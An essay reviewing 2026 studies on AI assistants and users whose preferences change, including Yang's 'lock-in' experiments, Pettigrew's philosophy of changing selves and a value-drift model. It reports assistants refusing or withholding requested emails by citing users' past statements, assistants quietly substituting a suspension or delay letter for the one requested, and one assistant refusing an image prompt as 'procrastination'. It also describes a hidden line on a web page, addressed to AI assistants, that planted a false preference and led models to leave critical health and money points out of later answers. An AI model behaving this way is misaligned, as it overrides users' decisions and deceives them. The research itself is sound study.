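Users don't always announce a change so clearly. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of generated conversations. One user likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice, but mentions only the new job. Each question offered five replies, and if a preference had changed, one of the four wrong replies usually suited the old preference. When models answered these questions wrongly, they chose that reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% expected by chance, so their bias towards old preferences was real but small. On 200 questions, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 22 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

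Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks to see how often events change preferences. Before a planned new experience, participants rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these ratings might have changed without the event, or changed back later, as many answers in panel surveys do. Still, large changes were common enough that an assistant with months of a user's history will probably encounter some.

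For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions, eight of them specifically about memory. One had wanted something iced on a hot day, and the companion replied with a reminder not to have anything cold. "He does not respect my current choice," the user said. The same person complained that the companion still treated them as guarded even when they spoke openly. Another objected to being treated as "introverted" in every situation. But users were also annoyed when a companion ignored things they had deliberately told it, so forgetting everything wouldn't satisfy them. The sample is too small to show how common these complaints are.

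### An executive who reverses course

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied how assistants respond when users plainly state a new direction. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override a current instruction without the user's permission.

In the main model test, six models each had ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months earlier. In one version, the executive kept insisting that the removal was right. In another, the executive wavered but tended to return to that view, and in a third, the executive came to see it as a mistake. In each version, the executive then reversed course without giving a reason. After the first two histories, the executive asked for an email offering Alex the job back. After the third, the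 executive asked for an announcement that the company would search outside for a replacement.

The models delivered the requested text in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 delivered it in all 45 of its runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. Yang also gave five of the models (all but Gemini) the same requests with no history, and they delivered the text in all 130 runs. The preceding conversation, rather than the request itself, must therefore explain why the models sometimes didn't deliver the text.

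The model refused outright in 24 of the 73 failures. In the other 49, it withheld the text and either questioned the decision or asked for an explanation. Two AI judges agreed that 44 of these 49 replies cited the executive's own earlier statements or commitments. But the models had spent ten rounds giving advice, and they may have been defending that advice as much as their view of the executive.

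Asking what has changed is also a reasonable response to an unexplained reversal. Yang didn't test how the models respond when a user gives a reason. Kimi's behavior after the wavering history is harder to defend. It delivered 4 of 15 emails, compared with 8 of 15 after the history of steady conviction, even though an executive who has voiced doubts for ten rounds has at least been thinking about the other side.

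Of the 197 texts the models delivered, 71 contained additions or changes that the executive hadn't requested, mostly apologies and other conciliatory language. This is weaker evidence of lock-in than the refusals, because a letter inviting someone back might well contain an apology anyway. For the comparison without a history, Yang reports how many texts the models delivered but not what they added.

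A second scenario produced more serious changes. Over ten turns, each model helped a founder work through concerns about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies contained that email. In 45 the model withheld it, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead. GPT-5.4, which stood in for GPT-5.5 here, wrote 13 of those 36 and never wrote the email the founder asked for.

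A model can have a view about the past without acting on it. When the executive in the first scenario explicitly invited the model's opinion, 268 of 270 replies gave one based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 delivered every text and then gave such an opinion every time. An assistant could likewise draft the worker's message to the manager and put any concerns outside the draft.

### Sixty people and a suspension letter

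Yang then tested how such replies affect people in a study of 360 adults in the United States. Each managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup, ranked their reasons for supporting it, and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All participants then selected full withdrawal, signed a statement explaining why, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had written all the assistant's replies in advance and randomly assigned each person to one of six.

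| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Finally preferred suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% | 43% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the person's top reason for investing | 47% | 0% | 53% | 65% |
| Reopened the decision without citing specific history | 55% | 0% | 45% | 57% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view | 61% | 0% | 39% | 57% |
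| Openly opposed acting at once, citing the history | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 12% | 75% | 13% | 70% |

The suspension letter kept the investment pending instead of ending it. Of the 60 people who received it, 45 sent it, and 11 of them still said afterwards that they meant to cancel. They may have missed the difference between suspending and cancelling, or accepted the letter and then gone back to their original decision. Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent it, so we can't tell which. People in this group rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did people whose assistant obeyed.

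The replies that openly questioned the decision instead led far fewer people to send a letter, although repeating the instruction would have produced one immediately. Even asking permission to comment reduced sending by 28 percentage points. Everyone in those groups who did send a letter sent the cancellation they had requested. Citing the person's own history made no detectable difference compared with reopening the decision without it, so the experiment doesn't show that reminders of the past are especially effective at stopping people.

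The last column of the table complicates the case for obedience. With the obedient assistant, 26 of 60 people ended up preferring suspension. Seven of the 60 sent nothing, so at least 19 of those 26 had sent the cancellation they asked for. Judged only by final preferences, the obedient assistant left more people with the wrong letter than the assistant that switched letters did.

But the switched letter probably caused some of the final preferences that seem to justify it. Of the people who received it, 70% ended up preferring suspension, compared with 43% of those whose assistant obeyed. The philosopher Pettigrew discusses this problem for "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. The assistant that obeyed at least let people change their minds on their own.

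The experiment has other limits. Yang, the sole author, settled disagreements between the AI judges that classified the delivered texts in the model test. The investment was fictional, the shared history was minutes old, and participants couldn't edit the letter themselves. They could ask for changes, but asking about the tone produced another suspension letter, and asking about the substance produced a cancellation. All 360 people selected withdrawal, which suggests that the story led them to it. That may be why so many later preferred something else. Yang also excluded 125 people who took part during a technical problem, though including them barely changed the results.

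Users may have even less chance to object when an assistant leaves something out. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had models summarise a web page containing a line with a hidden purpose, addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro always saved it as the user's own preference for short answers without warnings. When later asked everyday questions on topics such as health and money, Gemini left out a critical point in 93% of its answers and DeepSeek in 84%, almost always without saying so.

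### Impulse or second thoughts?

The case for trusting a user's earlier position is clearest when the new request comes from temptation. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock. Once they log on, they want to stay for thirty, and after logging off they wish they had stayed for five. An assistant that always follows the latest instruction would serve the preference that lasts only while the person is online. The weekend worker's message to the manager could be similar if it follows one dreadful Friday and the worker would regret it by Monday.

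But a reversal can also be the first thing a person has said on the subject after thinking about it. Habit, repetition, consistency pressure and a memory feature tend to keep an old request going, but they don't readily explain a sudden request for the opposite. The reversal therefore makes it less likely that the worker is just continuing a routine, though it could come from either impulse or reflection.

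*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes two deathbed requests that show how hard it can be to tell a change in someone's values from interference with values they still hold. Bill, a lifelong atheist, wants to call a priest because he is terrified. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed, and that fear is interfering with the way they normally guide his actions. Brenda, also an atheist, is moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican, returns to it every day, and finds God. She is fatally injured on the way home and also asks for a priest, but her request expresses what she now values. Both requests go against decades of atheism, but Brenda converted before she had any reason to fear death.

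The timing of a change and the reasons for it are therefore more useful than the length of the old record. If the worker says, "I know I've asked for Saturday plans all year, but my daughter plays football on Saturdays now," the worker is acknowledging the pattern and explaining why it should end. A message sent at midnight after an argument with the manager shows less sign of reflection, though the argument may have made the worker notice a months-old problem.

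A third possibility is that the preference hasn't changed, but the situation calls for setting it aside. The benchmark *PairPref* (2026) tests such cases. For example, a worker who likes working Saturdays may want this one free because their sister is visiting. The assistant should plan the free day without deleting the stored preference.

Simple scoring rules can hide these distinctions. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which the correct answer always follows the newer preference. This is a sensible way to check whether a model can handle a real update, but it can't show whether the model would recognise when the newer preference is a temptation.

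Even when the worker seems likely to be acting on impulse, the assistant has little justification for secretly writing a different message. The worker can choose not to send a draft, but can't make an informed choice about a change they haven't noticed. Yang recommends that assistants follow the current instruction if it is permissible, disclose any material departure from it outside the draft, and get explicit approval for that departure. Yang would have assistants pause only when the stakes are high enough, because the experiment showed that even a polite question can stop people from acting. A message that might get the worker fired could justify one question, but a request for a free Saturday wouldn't.

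### A rule the programmer wanted kept

Users sometimes say in advance which instruction should take priority. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture independently, and so told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class (a self-contained unit of code), the assistant declined because of the earlier rule, and the programmer was delighted.

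The assistant's behaviour looks like lock-in because it used the past as a reason to refuse a current request, but the programmer had authorised it to do so. In another report that Yang collected, a user asked for one more image prompt, calling it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused, although the user had never asked it to watch for procrastination.

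Both accounts come from Yang's collection of 118 public reports about history, continuity or other conflicts over what users wanted. The main search found 7,786 possible records, and Yang kept 109, all in English. The other nine came from a separate search of the Chinese-language platform Xiaohongshu. Because people post about experiences they find striking, and Yang selected the reports for relevance, the collection is evidence only that users describe both kinds of experience, not of how often assistants do this.

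Even when a user has authorised an assistant to enforce a rule, the assistant has to judge when the rule ends. Asking for a complete class breaks the programmer's rule, but saying "I've stopped trying to learn this, so please just write it" withdraws it. An assistant that refused the second request would be treating a rule meant to help the programmer learn as permanent. If it can't tell whether the programmer is breaking the rule or withdrawing it, it could ask whether the rule still applies.

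Some people want a contract they can't withdraw from. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando's pension scheme offers him a binding choice to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities after he retires. He wants this now, but knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. Signing would reduce his later self's autonomy if each self at each time has its own claim to it, but if autonomy belongs to the whole person, he may just be directing his life. The programmer's rule is easier to justify because the programmer can cancel it and it supports a continuing project, as one of Bratman's policies would.

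### A model of falling behind

An assistant that carries out every request faithfully could still hold users to their earlier values, through conversation alone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model this mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each user's values gradually adapt to changing circumstances, but the assistant's conversations pull the user towards an estimate of those values based on the past. For example, a worker whose new baby makes free weekends more valuable might keep hearing how well working Saturdays suits them.

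In the simplest version, with one user and circumstances that drift at a steady speed, the user ends up behind by

(α + λ)/(λw)

steps. Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its estimate, and w is how quickly the user adapts to circumstances. With no pull, the lag is 1/w. If w is 0.05, a user without an assistant is 20 steps behind. With the researchers' default values of 0.1 for both α and λ, the lag doubles to 40 steps. If the assistant updates five times as fast (λ = 0.5), it falls to 24.

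Their simulations gave similar results for populations of users who also influenced one another. After a sudden change in circumstances, people with strongly anchoring assistants took longer to adapt, and some populations became stuck. People in those populations kept using their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them.

These results depend on the assumption that assistants pull users towards their past values, which the model doesn't test. The model also assumes that everyone has an assistant and that adapting to circumstances is good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be a harmful one, such as an erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to earlier values might then protect people. Similarly, if the worker's new employer expects everyone to give up their weekends, an assistant that remembers how much the worker valued Sundays could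 be helpful.

Faster updating reduces the lag but risks overreaction. An assistant that replaced its whole estimate after every conversation would treat each bad day as a change of values. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustments could cause unwanted swings.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew proposes that people should make decisions using a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker's past self values weekend work at 8 and free weekends at 4. The present self values them at 3 and 7 respectively, and the future self at 5 and 6. If the past self gets a weight of 0.2, the present self 0.5 and the future self 0.3, free weekends win by 6.1 to 4.6. If the past self gets 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, weekend work wins by 6.4 to 5.0.

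The weights therefore matter a great deal. Pettigrew argues that past selves can earn some weight through sacrifices that benefit the present self. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends to practise and to study at school. Then she lost interest in music and decided to study physics, using a university place that her schoolwork had helped her win. Pettigrew thinks she may, and perhaps must, give her former ambition some weight. But a past self creates no such obligation if it gave something up to get something back later. The worker's past self has a stronger claim if it gave up Sundays to give the later self more choices than if it did so to commit the later self to the same career.

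This is a theory of how someone should choose for themselves, and it doesn't authorise an assistant to do the weighing for them. The assistant's view would also be lopsided, because it has a record of the past and almost no information about the future. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that a system which learns only from historical preferences gives future selves no weight. The assistant shouldn't count each old session as a separate vote either. In Pettigrew's account, a self can last for years, until the person's preferences change, so nine months of matching requests may all come from one self.

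Pettigrew also asks when a person has to endorse a preference for it to count as autonomous. If endorsing it while they have it is enough, some addicts' preferences will count, but if they must have endorsed it beforehand, many parents' preferences won't, because they would once have rejected the priorities they acquired when their children arrived. Pettigrew leaves this problem unsolved. The worker may have sincerely endorsed weekend work in March and just as sincerely endorse giving it up in November. If so, the earlier endorsement is no reason to withhold the message to the manager.
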